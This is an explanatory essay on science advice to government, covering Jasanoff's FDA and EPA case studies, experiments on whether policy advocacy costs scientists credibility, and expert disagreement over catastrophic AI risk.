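Sulfites stop food from discolouring, but doctors had reported severe and sometimes fatal allergic reactions to them. The FDA asked a federation of biological societies to review the reports and advise it on how to classify the risk. In a draft, the federation's panel concluded that sulfites endangered sensitive people, such as those with asthma, and that warning labels in restaurants and markets were the best answer. It then held a public meeting, where consumer groups, the food industry and researchers gave evidence. Afterwards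 the panel still thought that sulfites were safe for most people and dangerous for a few, but instead of labels it now recommended banning sulfites on some foods, notably the fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA followed this advice, and nobody seriously objected.

The FDA had let the panel decide how far to go, and the panel went well beyond questions of fact. Whether a label is enough depends partly on whether diners will see it, and partly on how much trouble restaurants should take to protect a small minority of their customers. By Pielke's definitions, the panel was engaging in issue advocacy. This caused no outcry, probably because the people who stood to lose had already given their views and because the ban was narrow.

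For the sweetener aspartame, the FDA set up a process closer to a trial. Three scientists sat on a board as judges, other scientists testified, and scientists rather than lawyers asked all the questions. The FDA had decided in advance that the board would deal with the science and the agency would make the regulatory decision. The board was fairly good at identifying what the witnesses disagreed about, but critics suspected it of favouring certain disciplines and institutions, and lawyers complained that its decision did not cite the record. The board concluded that more tests were needed to determine whether aspartame caused brain tumours. The FDA overrode the board and approved certain uses without waiting for those tests.

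The board and the FDA disagreed about how much evidence is enough, which the facts alone cannot settle. Because the procedure kept policy out of the hearing, nobody there could discuss how much risk would justify a delay. Still, the failure was mild. The FDA's reputation survived, and an admirer of the science court could say that the board advised and the agency decided, as they should.

In the late 1970s, EPA staff proposed a new limit for ozone, a component of smog, in the air, and the agency's official advisory committee found fault with the science behind it. The EPA bypassed the committee by consulting another panel, led by Carl Shy, a scientist known to want stricter controls. It also argued that some of the questions the law raised, such as what counts as an "adverse health effect", were policy questions and therefore outside the committee's remit. The oil industry's trade association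 sued. The court upheld the standard but regarded the failure to consult the official committee fully as serious, and scientists and policy analysts also criticised the agency.

When the standard next came up for review, the EPA met its committee at least twice, once over the summary of the evidence and once over the reasons for the proposed limit. It also let the committee discuss what counted as an adverse health effect and how to estimate the risk. The committee ended up supporting the EPA's way of estimating risk, which had troubled the previous committee. Jasanoff concedes that the EPA had improved its methods in the meantime, but the meeting transcripts suggest to her that discussion also won over some sceptics. Ozone is the most useful of the four cases because the agency and the pollutant stayed the same while the procedure changed.

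The outcome was different for Alar, a chemical that apple growers sprayed on their trees. EPA staff concluded from animal studies that it posed a significant risk of cancer and should come off the market promptly. Pesticide law required a trial-like process in which a panel of outside scientists judged the staff's work. The panel found that all the animal studies were flawed and should not be used to calculate the risk. The EPA felt it could only ask the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to do more tests. Environmental groups sued to force the agency to act sooner but lost on a point of procedure.

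Uniroyal's tests apparently confirmed that Alar caused cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published its own alarming risk assessment, based partly on studies that the panel had rejected. The assessment drew national attention, and Uniroyal withdrew Alar under pressure from consumers. Environmentalists suspected that the panel had been on the industry's side.

The panel may have been right about the studies, but it treated whether they were good enough as a purely scientific question and answered it like researchers, who can always wait for better data. That effectively decided that Alar would stay on sale. The EPA's judgment of whether the evidence was good enough to act on no longer counted, although the question was also the agency's to answer.

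### Separate committees, shared questions

Jasanoff concludes that scientists should have an institutionally separate role from policy makers, but that nobody should try to separate the scientific questions rigidly from the political ones.

A separate committee is valuable because somebody can always demand more research before a decision, and an independent judgement that the evidence is sufficient is more credible than the agency's own. The EPA lacked that support over ozone in the 1970s. The questions themselves are harder to divide between committee and agency, because the disputed ones, such as what counts as harm, are both scientific and political. An agency that reserves them for itself antagonises its scientists, as the EPA did over ozone, and a panel that takes them over displaces the agency, as happened with Alar. If the agency and the committee work through them together, both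 have reasons to defend the answer.

The advice that held up came from committees that were visibly separate from the agency but free to negotiate where science ended. A science arbiter could not have done the ozone committee's work, because it would have declined to discuss what an adverse health effect is. An honest broker would have set out several definitions and left the agency to choose. The ozone committee helped settle on one, which fits Jasanoff's objection in her review of Pielke that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the choice.

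### Serviceable truth

Jasanoff calls what a good committee produces "serviceable truth". She defines it in *The Fifth Branch*, and again in *Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015), as knowledge that passes tests of scientific acceptability and supports a reasoned decision, and that also assures people exposed to a risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests "on the altar of an impossible scientific certainty". She chose the word "serviceable" because the job of science in such settings is to help people who have a claim to justice or protection, more than to mirror nature.

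The definition is stricter than it may sound. In 1946 a California court made Charlie Chaplin keep supporting a girl even though blood tests had shown that she was not his daughter. The ruling may have served the child, but "Chaplin is the father" would not be a serviceable truth, because it fails the definition's scientific test. The aspartame board's call for more research was scientifically respectable but gave the FDA little help with its decision. The Alar panel's verdict did nothing to reassure people who were eating treated apples while Uniroyal did its tests. Of the four reviews, the sulfites review comes closest to meeting the whole definition.

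In Jasanoff's view, American law already requires something similar, because agencies must have "substantial evidence" for their standards but don't need absolute certainty. A federal appeals court likewise ruled in 1976 that the EPA could act without "95% certainties".

Jasanoff is also wary of giving committee seats to official representatives of industry and environmental groups, because a committee with open political ties is less able to certify that the science is sound. Scientists vigorously rejected such a proposal for the EPA's Science Advisory Board. She would rather the agency informally chose scientists with a range of scientific and philosophical positions. She admits that this depends on the agency's integrity, which is sometimes lacking. In 1983 a congressional investigation disclosed a "hit list" of scientists whom EPA staff had allegedly considered too environmentalist for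 the board.

Jasanoff argues that advisers should start early, because the longer they and the agency work separately, the more their interpretations of the evidence diverge. Ideally they would meet repeatedly, as they did over ozone, but that costs too much for most decisions. A cheaper alternative is to let outside scientists make the first assessment, as with sulfites, but this is realistic only for fairly narrow questions. Meetings should let advisers, officials and other interested people talk to one another, because cross-examination tends to harden their positions.

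Sometimes Congress has already drawn the line, which leaves nothing to negotiate. An FDA panel confirmed that certain colour additives posed only a negligible risk of cancer. In 1987 a court held that this made no difference, because the law banned any colour additive shown to cause cancer, however small the risk.

### Boundary organisations and chief scientific advisers

Committees disband or change members, and later scholars became interested in permanent bodies that do the same work. In *Between politics and science*, the political scientist David Guston (2000) described what he called boundary organisations, which answer to both scientists and politicians. Such a body needs the support of both groups, so it has a reason to keep each satisfied. Lemos and Kirchhoff, in *Boundary Organizations*, describe the shift in thinking behind this idea, from a total separation of science and decision-making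 to a blurred boundary that still protects each from the other. Shy's panel looked like politics interfering with science, while the Alar panel looked like science taking over policy.

The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry set up in 1980, has some of these features. The two had been persistent adversaries, but they agreed to pay jointly for research on the health effects of vehicle emissions, with advisory panels and reviews to stop either from controlling the results. The Office of Technology Assessment, with its board of legislators and its outside experts, fits the description better. Its closure in 1995 also shows a weakness of the arrangement, since either side can end it alone.

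Individual advisers inside government negotiate as well. For *Perfecting the 'elevator pitch'?*, Palmer, Owens and Doubleday (2018) interviewed sixteen people about the chief scientific advisers in British government departments. Ten of the sixteen held or had held such a post. Official guidance describes these advisers as a channel for good evidence to ministers, but the interviewees described a much less tidy job.

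The advisers needed standing as working scientists to be credible, but they also needed officials to accept them as colleagues to get a hearing. One thought it "almost disingenuous" to keep up an academic career while advising. Formal meetings did not give them enough access, so one adviser used to wait for ministers at the bottom of the lift, and a former government chief scientific adviser went in by the back door of 10 Downing Street. Some insisted on giving their advice in private, whatever was announced later. They also did more than report facts. One spent about four hours with a minister working out what to say about a problem on which the data were very poor, and they were not comfortable with the minister's speech to the Commons until version 18.

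That session was a small example of the negotiation Jasanoff describes, since the adviser and the minister decided together how much certainty to claim. Yet the same advisers stressed their independence and scientific credentials when they explained why people should listen to them. Palmer and colleagues contrast these British advisers, who combined science with judgement in ministers' offices, with the Health Council of the Netherlands, which keeps its distance from politics through its routines and then combines the two in its published reports.

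The study is small, covers one country and relies on what advisers and their colleagues said about their own work. Palmer and colleagues did not try to measure the effect of the advice, so their interviews are good evidence that negotiation is an ordinary part of the job, but not that it leads to better decisions. The interviews also raise a problem that was absent from the sulfites case, where the panel changed its advice after a public meeting and anyone could see which arguments it had heard. When a minister and an adviser agree privately on how much doubt to admit, the public sees only the result.

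### What the four cases can prove

With only four cases, the pattern could be luck. If procedure made no difference and two of the four reviews were going to end well anyway, the two successes would be the two discussions one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two cases from four. Jasanoff also picked the cases knowing how they had ended. The cases differ in more than procedure, too. Sulfites caused acute reactions that doctors could observe, and keeping them off salad bars was cheap, so a trial might have handled them perfectly well. With aspartame and Alar, scientists had to work out whether a chemical might cause cancer, which is a harder question under any procedure.

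In Jasanoff's defence, her argument rests on more than the number of cases that came out right. Her publisher notes that *The Fifth Branch* also covers other controversies, including nitrites in food and Love Canal, and the ozone case compares the EPA with itself. The cases also suggest how trial-like procedure does harm. In both trial-like reviews, the scientists and the agency disagreed about how much evidence was enough, and the format gave them no good way to discuss it. That is a reasonable ground for preferring discussion where the law allows a choice, but not for expecting it to make up for an agency's bad evidence.

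Another difficulty is that success here mostly means that people stopped arguing. Jasanoff judges the sulfites panel by the lack of serious opposition to the ban. But a committee and an agency can agree on something false, and a courteous, well-run process may make the error harder to correct. Her defenders could answer that nobody knows for certain which advice is correct when an agency has to act, and that correct advice does no good if everybody rejects it. Committees also can't agree on whatever is convenient, because their advice must be scientifically acceptable.

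This answer is fair for the day of the decision, but less so for the years afterwards. Uniroyal's tests provided a check on the Alar panel that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Researchers could look for similar checks on many committees and compare how often later evidence overturned the advice of those that negotiated and those that did not. That comparison would be better evidence than any number of cases that ended quietly.

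### Hidden values and industry influence

Negotiation can also hide political choices behind scientists, and Jasanoff herself gives some of the best examples. She reports the political scientist Shep Melnick's complaint that the EPA set air quality standards as if pollution did no harm below a certain level, despite contrary evidence. Because the standards looked like technical findings, the agency's political leaders escaped responsibility for the standards' costs. Other critics found that a group of federal agencies had concealed political judgements about cancer risk in words like "conservative" and "prudent".

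In 1990 a committee of the EPA's Science Advisory Board published a report on which environmental risks mattered most. One of the committee's two chairs was a policy maker, and the committee said plainly that subjective values always would, and should, influence such rankings. The journal *Science* nevertheless ran an article on the report under the headline "Counting on Science at EPA". Jasanoff observes that the committee's independence had given scientific authority to work that clearly mixed science with policy.

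Her own recommendation is open to the same objection, because she wants to keep the scientists' role separate "for symbolic reasons". If the public takes the separation as a sign that the advice is pure science when it is really a compromise, the public is misled. The result would be close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy, except that a committee and an agency would be doing it together.

Jasanoff replies, persuasively, that insisting on pure science hides more, because values still shape the choice of studies and the standard of proof but nobody may discuss them. The 1990 committee had concealed nothing, and the sulfites panel had heard its evidence in public. More recently, she has called for more inclusive ways of framing policy questions, more attention to dissenters and more humility about where science falls short. *Returning from the Brink*, a response to her in Issues in Science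 and Technology, likewise favors open decision-making over appeals to contested facts. Her reply holds for committees that say which parts of their advice they negotiated, but not for the adviser and the minister with their eighteen drafts.

Negotiation may also favour whoever can afford to take part. A chemical company can send experts to every meeting, while a consumer group may struggle to send anyone. In 1981 the EPA defended its lenient policy on formaldehyde by appealing to a "science court" that consisted mainly of industry experts and EPA staff. The name suggests that industry can gain influence in trial-like formats too, and the panel that environmentalists accused of siding with industry over Alar was trial-like. Industry also wanted science strictly separated from policy. As Issues in Science and Technology's *Back from the Brink* recounts, American companies had spent years accusing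 the agencies of letting politics contaminate science before the bid for a separate science panel in the early 1980s. Consumer groups probably protected the sulfites review by taking part, and negotiation has little to recommend it when only one side does.

Palmer and colleagues cite the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who argue that people can and should separate the technical phase of a decision from the political one. Mazur's trial over power lines gives them some support, since the two sides managed to isolate their factual claims. But a regulator with an agreed list of facts would still have to decide whether those facts justified acting, and the aspartame board and the FDA disagreed on that question.

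Someone has to hold advisory committees to account. Center for Genetics and Society's *Watching the Watchers* (2013) asks who should do so, and whether being answerable to science is enough. It probably isn't, because other scientists can check a committee's data but have no special standing to judge its compromises. Courts can help by making agencies explain their decisions. In Jasanoff's reading, the US Supreme Court's 2007 ruling about the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases was based less on the strength of climate science than on the law and the agency's failure to give adequate reasons. The court held that if the EPA thought the science too uncertain for a reasoned judgement, it had to say so.

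## Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Much of the argument over the adviser's role rests on the prediction that scientists who argue for a policy will lose credibility. Scientists seem to take this seriously. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 58% of scientists were willing to engage in advocacy but only 29% did so. Fear of losing credibility is one reason scientists give for holding back. Unlike claims about a citizen's duties, this prediction can be tested, and researchers have mostly done so by showing members of the public a text attributed to a fictional scientist and asking what they think of the scientist.

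### What people say they want

Most people favour advocacy by scientists when asked about it in general. Cologna and colleagues found in 2021 that 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. People expected an advocate to be less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a much larger survey of 71,922 people, found that in most countries, most people trusted scientists and agreed that they should engage more in society and policymaking.

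Small changes in the question affect the answers, though. Bromme, Mede and colleagues (2022) report in *An anchor in troubled times* that 56% of Germans agreed in September 2019 that political decisions should be based on science, when the question was about climate protests. In April 2020, when it was about the coronavirus, 81% agreed. But Germans were more divided over whether scientists should get involved in politics, and opposition to their involvement grew once the pandemic began. Anyone who holds the linear model can want both more science in political decisions and less political involvement by scientists, because on that model the scientific findings determine the decision and scientists don't have to make it.

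A general question about advocacy also lets people imagine whichever advocate they like. Someone who wants a carbon tax probably pictures a scientist calling for one. To find out how people respond when the scientist calls for something else, researchers have to show them a specific recommendation.

### One scientist and one recommendation

John Kotcher of George Mason University and colleagues tested this in an experiment in 2014 and published the results in 2017. In the experiment, which Jacobs describes in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of an invented Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts by Wilson. The first reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million, and the second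 added the risks of climate change. The third discussed the pros and cons of two policies. The fourth urged action without saying what kind. The last two each backed a specific policy, one limiting carbon dioxide from power plants and the other building more nuclear plants.

In Pielke's terms, the posts range from pure scientist through honest broker to issue advocate. Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for nuclear plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes that loss as slight. None of the advocacy noticeably changed people's trust in climate scientists as a group. The post that weighed two policies did no better than the one that called for limits on power plants, which counts against the expectation that even-handedness earns extra trust.

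Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, and Kotcher's team suspected that readers thought Wilson was using climate change as an excuse to promote them. The team concluded that people may object to the position more than to the advocacy. That seems plausible, but two policies are too few to show whether Wilson lost credibility because the policy was unpopular or because of something peculiar to nuclear power.

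The experiment could also have missed small losses of credibility. If the six groups were equal in size, about 206 people read each post, so the margin of error for a comparison between two posts is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings vary. It would probably not have detected a real loss of a tenth of a standard deviation.

In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, one of Kotcher's co-authors pointed out other limits of the experiment. Participants saw only a post in which Wilson promoted an interview, not the interview in which he made his case. They rated all six posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment reveals little about partisan statements. Wilson was also an older white man, which is what people expect a scientist to be, and other scientists might have less latitude.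 The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to mistake them for "a green light", according to the publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

Members of the same team then varied the subject in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). In this study, 2,453 American adults read what they took to be an extract from a USA Today opinion piece by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version described only the dangers, the second added a mild proposal, and the third added a contested one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the contested one was a law requiring every American to get an annual flu shot.

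Readers rated Wilson on nine qualities, such as honesty, competence and concern for society, and the researchers averaged these into a score from 1 to 8. The table shows how much each proposal changed the score, compared with describing only the dangers. The figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which fixed errors in the original data. An asterisk marks a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

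| Topic | Mild proposal | Contested proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Flu** | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| **Marijuana** | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| **Severe weather** | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| **Climate change** | +0.30* | −0.01 |

Advocacy raised Wilson's credibility three times and clearly lowered it once. The loss over flu shots was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The text may have made it worse, because Wilson called compulsory vaccination of the whole country a "simple and inexpensive action", in the same words he used for the signs about hand washing. A reader could reasonably doubt the judgement of someone who saw no difference between them. (The on-screen scale also had eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7, a mistake that affected every group and so probably matters little to the comparison.)

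Beall and colleagues also asked readers why they thought Wilson had written the piece. Whenever he proposed a law, readers were more likely to think he wanted to persuade people. Those who thought so did not rate his credibility lower, and on flu and climate change they rated it slightly higher. Readers who believed that Wilson wanted to serve the public or was giving his scientific assessment most consistently rated him as more credible, though the call for compulsory flu shots weakened the belief that he wanted to serve the public. This part of the study is weaker evidence than the table because the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random. People who already find someone credible may credit them with good motives.

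The most recent of these experiments had an even milder subject, replacing garden tiles with plants. In January 2025 van Sebille and colleagues showed 996 Dutch adults an article on it, adapted from a website where scientists answer the public's questions about climate. In one version an invented professor wrote as a science arbiter. In the other he wrote as an issue advocate, telling readers to "get rid of those garden tiles" and mentioning that he had done so at home. Readers found the advocate more credible, though the researchers had predicted no difference. This was mainly because he seemed more sensitive and more caring about society, but his version made readers no more likely to feel called to act.

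The advocate's text differed in other ways, however. It admitted that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate, and it told a personal story, so readers may have responded to the professor's frankness and friendliness more than to his advocacy. Few people have strong feelings about garden tiles, so the result may not apply to more divisive issues. Still, it is evidence against the idea that advocacy always damages a scientist's credibility, an idea the severe weather results had already made hard to believe.

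### Claiming that science has settled the policy

Scientists can recommend the same policy in very different ways. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) compared these two approaches in German disputes over closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves in residential areas. They define an epistocrat as someone who claims that scientific knowledge proves a policy right and so leaves nothing for society to debate.

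About 2,000 people took part in the experiment on each dispute. They first gave their own views, then read a short news story in which an invented Professor Justus Schmidt reported a finding and drew a conclusion about policy. The researchers varied which side Schmidt took and how he put his conclusion. As an epistocrat who wanted schools open, he said that politicians "must now listen to the science". As an honest broker, he said there were good reasons to keep schools open, but that people were still getting infected and society should discuss how to weigh all this.

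Readers rated their trust in Schmidt on a seven-point scale. In the disputes over flights and wolves, he scored between 0.37 and 0.45 points higher as an honest broker, whichever side he took. In the pandemic dispute, he gained only 0.15 points when he wanted schools closed, just short of statistical significance, and almost nothing when he wanted them open.

The broker's style raised trust mostly among readers who disagreed with the scientist. In the disputes over flights and wolves, it raised trust by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations among readers whose views were one standard deviation from the average on the opposing side. Readers who agreed with him mostly trusted him equally with either style, though those who wanted schools open trusted him slightly less when he used the broker's style.

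This is good evidence about tone and candour, but weaker evidence about Pielke's honest broker than the experiment's label suggests. Schmidt recommends a policy in both versions and never lays out a range of options. By Pielke's definitions, the "honest broker" in this experiment is an open issue advocate who admits that other things matter. The epistocrat presents a policy as if it were a finding, which makes him close to a stealth issue advocate. The experiment therefore supports Pielke's warning against stealth advocacy better than his case for widening the range of options. It also had no version in which Schmidt reported his finding without recommending a policy, so it cannot show whether his polite recommendation reduced his credibility.

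Readers may also have found the epistocrat rude. Post and Bienzeisler partly checked for this in the wolf experiment, where the difference in trust mostly followed whether readers thought the story left something for society to debate. They did not measure whether Schmidt changed anyone's mind about the policy. He might have been more persuasive as an epistocrat, and if so, an adviser in an emergency might accept some loss of trust to persuade more people. In a pandemic study they cite, candid information about a vaccine's drawbacks increased people's trust in the authorities but made them less willing to take the vaccine.

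The experiments bear on Lackey's advice that scientists who advocate should say so openly. Post and Bienzeisler conclude from earlier experiments on scientists who state their values, including one by Elliott and colleagues (2017), that a value judgement need not damage a scientist's credibility. They also conclude that trust seems to fall when people suspect that political preferences are influencing the scientist. If they are right, a toxicologist who says "I care most about children's health, and here is how far that affected my reading of the data" will probably be trusted more than one whose readers discover the preference themselves. Readers who don't share the declared value might still trust the toxicologist less.

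### When a journal endorses a candidate

The largest credibility losses in this literature come from electoral politics. Before the 2020 US presidential election, the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In the summer of 2021, Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

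Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated Nature 0.85 of a standard deviation lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. Biden supporters rated it about 0.1 higher for being well informed and no different for being unbiased. The endorsement did not noticeably change either group's opinion of Biden or Trump.

As a measure closer to behaviour, Zhang also let participants request articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. They could choose Nature, the Mayo Clinic, news sites or any combination of them. Among Trump supporters, the share who requested Nature's article fell from 37% to about 23%, even though the Delta variant was surging and they had good reason to want the information. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by a much smaller 0.13 to 0.16 of a standard deviation.

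Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* reports on a 2026 paper by Syropoulos and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 6,281 participants on journals' endorsements in 2020 and 2024. Some participants read a neutral description of a journal, while others read the same description with excerpts from its endorsement. The endorsements lowered trust in science among moderates as well as conservatives and had little effect on liberals. Pielke has opposed such endorsements for years and is not a detached reporter, but the result agrees with Zhang's.

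The experiments show that an endorsement can lower trust on the day somebody reads about it, but they don't show how much of the long decline in Republicans' trust endorsements caused. According to APS News (2024), the share of Republicans who trust scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 66% in October 2024, while among Democrats it fell only from 91% to 88%. Those years also included lockdowns, school closures and vaccine mandates, which may have lowered trust too.

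### Why the results differ

The losses in credibility range from nothing to almost one standard deviation, and whether readers agreed with the recommendation explains much of the difference. In Post and Bienzeisler's experiment on shooting wolves, each extra point of support for protecting wolves, on a seven-point scale, lowered trust in Schmidt by 0.42 points. A reader at 6 on that scale would trust him about 1.7 points less than a reader at 2, a gap nearly four times the effect of changing his style.

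Readers also don't see scientists as neutral to begin with. Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte (2024), in *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists*, found that people across the political spectrum hold stereotypes about scientists' politics, such as that scientists are liberal, and that these stereotypes strongly affect how people's own politics relate to their trust. The conservatives in Kotcher's experiment found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that even describing a danger can affect how people see a scientist's politics if the subject is controversial enough. A science arbiter avoids some of the loss of credibility that comes from advocacy, but may still lose credibility because of the subject.

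People also react when scientists defy their expectations. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a persuasive message from climate scientists raised trust among people who had been led to expect persuasion and lowered it among people who expected information. Zhang's results fit this. Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely that Nature would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. Scientists who campaign openly may therefore lose less trust than supposedly neutral advisers who suddenly start campaigning. This favours scientists who declare their role early and gives official advisers more reason than professors to be careful.

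Pielke distinguishes instead between individuals and institutions, and thinks institutions have more to lose because they claim to serve everybody. The argument is sensible, but these experiments cannot confirm it, because the individuals recommended policies while the institutions endorsed candidates. A fair test would attribute the same statement to a professor and to a journal. Partisanship may matter more than who is speaking. Pielke himself cites research on academics' Twitter posts, which found that individual scientists also lose credibility as they express their politics more strongly.

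An adviser's other job may also affect their credibility. Social Science Space's *Social science expertise need credible engagement to reach the public* (2026) reports that readers tended to find authors less credible when they were introduced as both scholars and practitioners. Readers seemed to think that working as a practitioner compromised a scholar's independence. Advisers with two roles, like Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, might therefore lose credibility even if they don't advocate anything in public.

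Experiments on single statements provide little evidence about the effects of a long campaign. Wilson and Schmidt had no track record, and readers judged them within minutes of first reading about them. Suppose that each public statement lowered a scientist's credibility by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Kotcher's experiment could not have detected so small a drop, but twenty of them would total a full standard deviation if they added up. They might not, since people come to expect advocacy from a known advocate. Researchers could test this by showing the same readers statements over several months from a scientist who keeps to findings and from one who keeps advocating the same policy.

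### Scientists who work on AI

Artificial intelligence researchers start with less public trust than other scientists, but that trust is less partisan. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a national panel of American adults to rate scientists from 1 to 5 on thirteen qualities. In February 2025, AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. They did worst on whether their work has unintended consequences.

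Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher overall than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists, whom the survey had covered in 2023. The study didn't test advocacy, but if political disagreement causes most of the damage to credibility, AI scientists who recommend a policy should lose less credibility with partisan readers than climate scientists do, as long as the parties don't divide over AI. AI scientists' poor score on unintended consequences is harder to interpret. One who warns of danger might seem refreshingly honest, or might remind people that AI scientists built the technology.

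### Ministers and officials

These are all studies of the public, and the people who receive official advice are in a different position. Ministers can question their advisers and see whether past advice was any good. They may also worry less about an adviser's honesty than about embarrassment, as the dismissal of David Nutt suggests. *'Follow the science'* (Seyd, Hamm and colleagues, 2024) is a little closer to the adviser's case because it examines trust in the scientists who advised governments during the pandemic, including people's views of the advisers' part in decisions, but it too is a study of citizens' trust.

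The evidence about politicians is mostly anecdotal, and the anecdotes conflict. Frank Press, who had been President Carter's science adviser, led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, when President Reagan proposed a missile defence system. Press told Pielke in 2006 that about 60% of the academy's members had signed a petition against the system. He believed that politicians would then dismiss any report from the academy, however balanced the committee, and the academy never studied the question. His fear was reasonable, but it was never tested. By contrast, the two congressional staff members who told Bruce Smith about their favourite lobbyists both trusted declared advocates.

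A study could measure how much officials believe an adviser by how far the adviser's estimate moves their own. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a crop disease will reach the country, and an adviser puts it at 60%. If the official then settles on 40%, he or she has moved half the distance, so the adviser's estimate has a weight of 0.5. If the same estimate from a known campaigner moves the official only to 30%, the weight is 0.25, so the adviser's campaigning has halved the influence of the advice.

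Researchers could ask civil servants, legislative staff and former ministers to judge several invented advisers, varying at random whether each adviser had kept quiet, set out options, openly backed a policy or campaigned against the government. Three hundred officials judging four advisers each would provide 1,200 judgements, about as many as Kotcher had. The study should also vary whether the adviser's estimate helps their cause, because an official has good reason both to discount an alarming figure from someone who campaigns for tighter controls and to listen when the same campaigner says the danger is small.

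Advisers need officials to do more than believe them, so the researchers should also ask officials which advisers they would invite back and which they would trust with an unpublished draft. Nutt's critics in government could have accepted all his figures and still excluded him from meetings. Invented profiles cannot reproduce years of working together, so the researchers would also need real records. They could check whether departments accepted fewer of a committee's recommendations after one of its members began to campaign, compared with committees whose members did not. They would still have to establish the order of events, since advisers often start campaigning because a department has already stopped taking their advice.

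## Whether catastrophic AI risk is a dispute about facts or about values

Catastrophic AI risk as a whole fails both parts of Pielke's test, because people disagree about the values at stake and the scientific uncertainty is high. A warning that AI could kill millions of people therefore differs from the shout of "tornado" in Pielke's auditorium, though the two seem alike. Some parts of the problem come much closer to passing the test than others.

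### What people want besides survival

Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people disagree about how much to give up to avoid one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, accepts that the risks can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make them very small. He wants to slow AI development without stopping it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds this absurdly timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85, and he wants to stop the car.

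Delaying AI also harms some people. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, some people who are ill now will die because of a slowdown. The people it would protect are mostly others, who may be younger or not yet born.

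People also disagree about who should hold power over the technology. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more worried about Amodei, who proposes to regulate the speed of a race his own company is winning. Neither worry is far-fetched. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies will join China and Russia as authoritarian states by 2040. Someone who fears this outcome most may see a slowdown run by a few companies and one government as a danger in itself.

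Some of these disagreements are less about values than they look. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects that it will take many years to make superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) safe. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Good evidence about how hard the safety problem is could therefore bring the two closer, though it would do much less to settle a disagreement over values, such as one between a cancer patient and a parent of small children.

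### How far apart the experts are

The most often quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that one question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. More than two years later, an audience at Harvard answered a similar question before a public event on AI risk. Their median was between 40% and 60%, though people who attend such events tend to be worried already.

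*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. Participants answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, and averaged 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With practical precautions in place, the estimates for five risks were still above 10%.

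Those percentages are alarming partly because the threshold for a catastrophe was low. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind. The 95% confidence interval they give for the dangerous-capabilities figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely they measured the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates may have varied much more widely.

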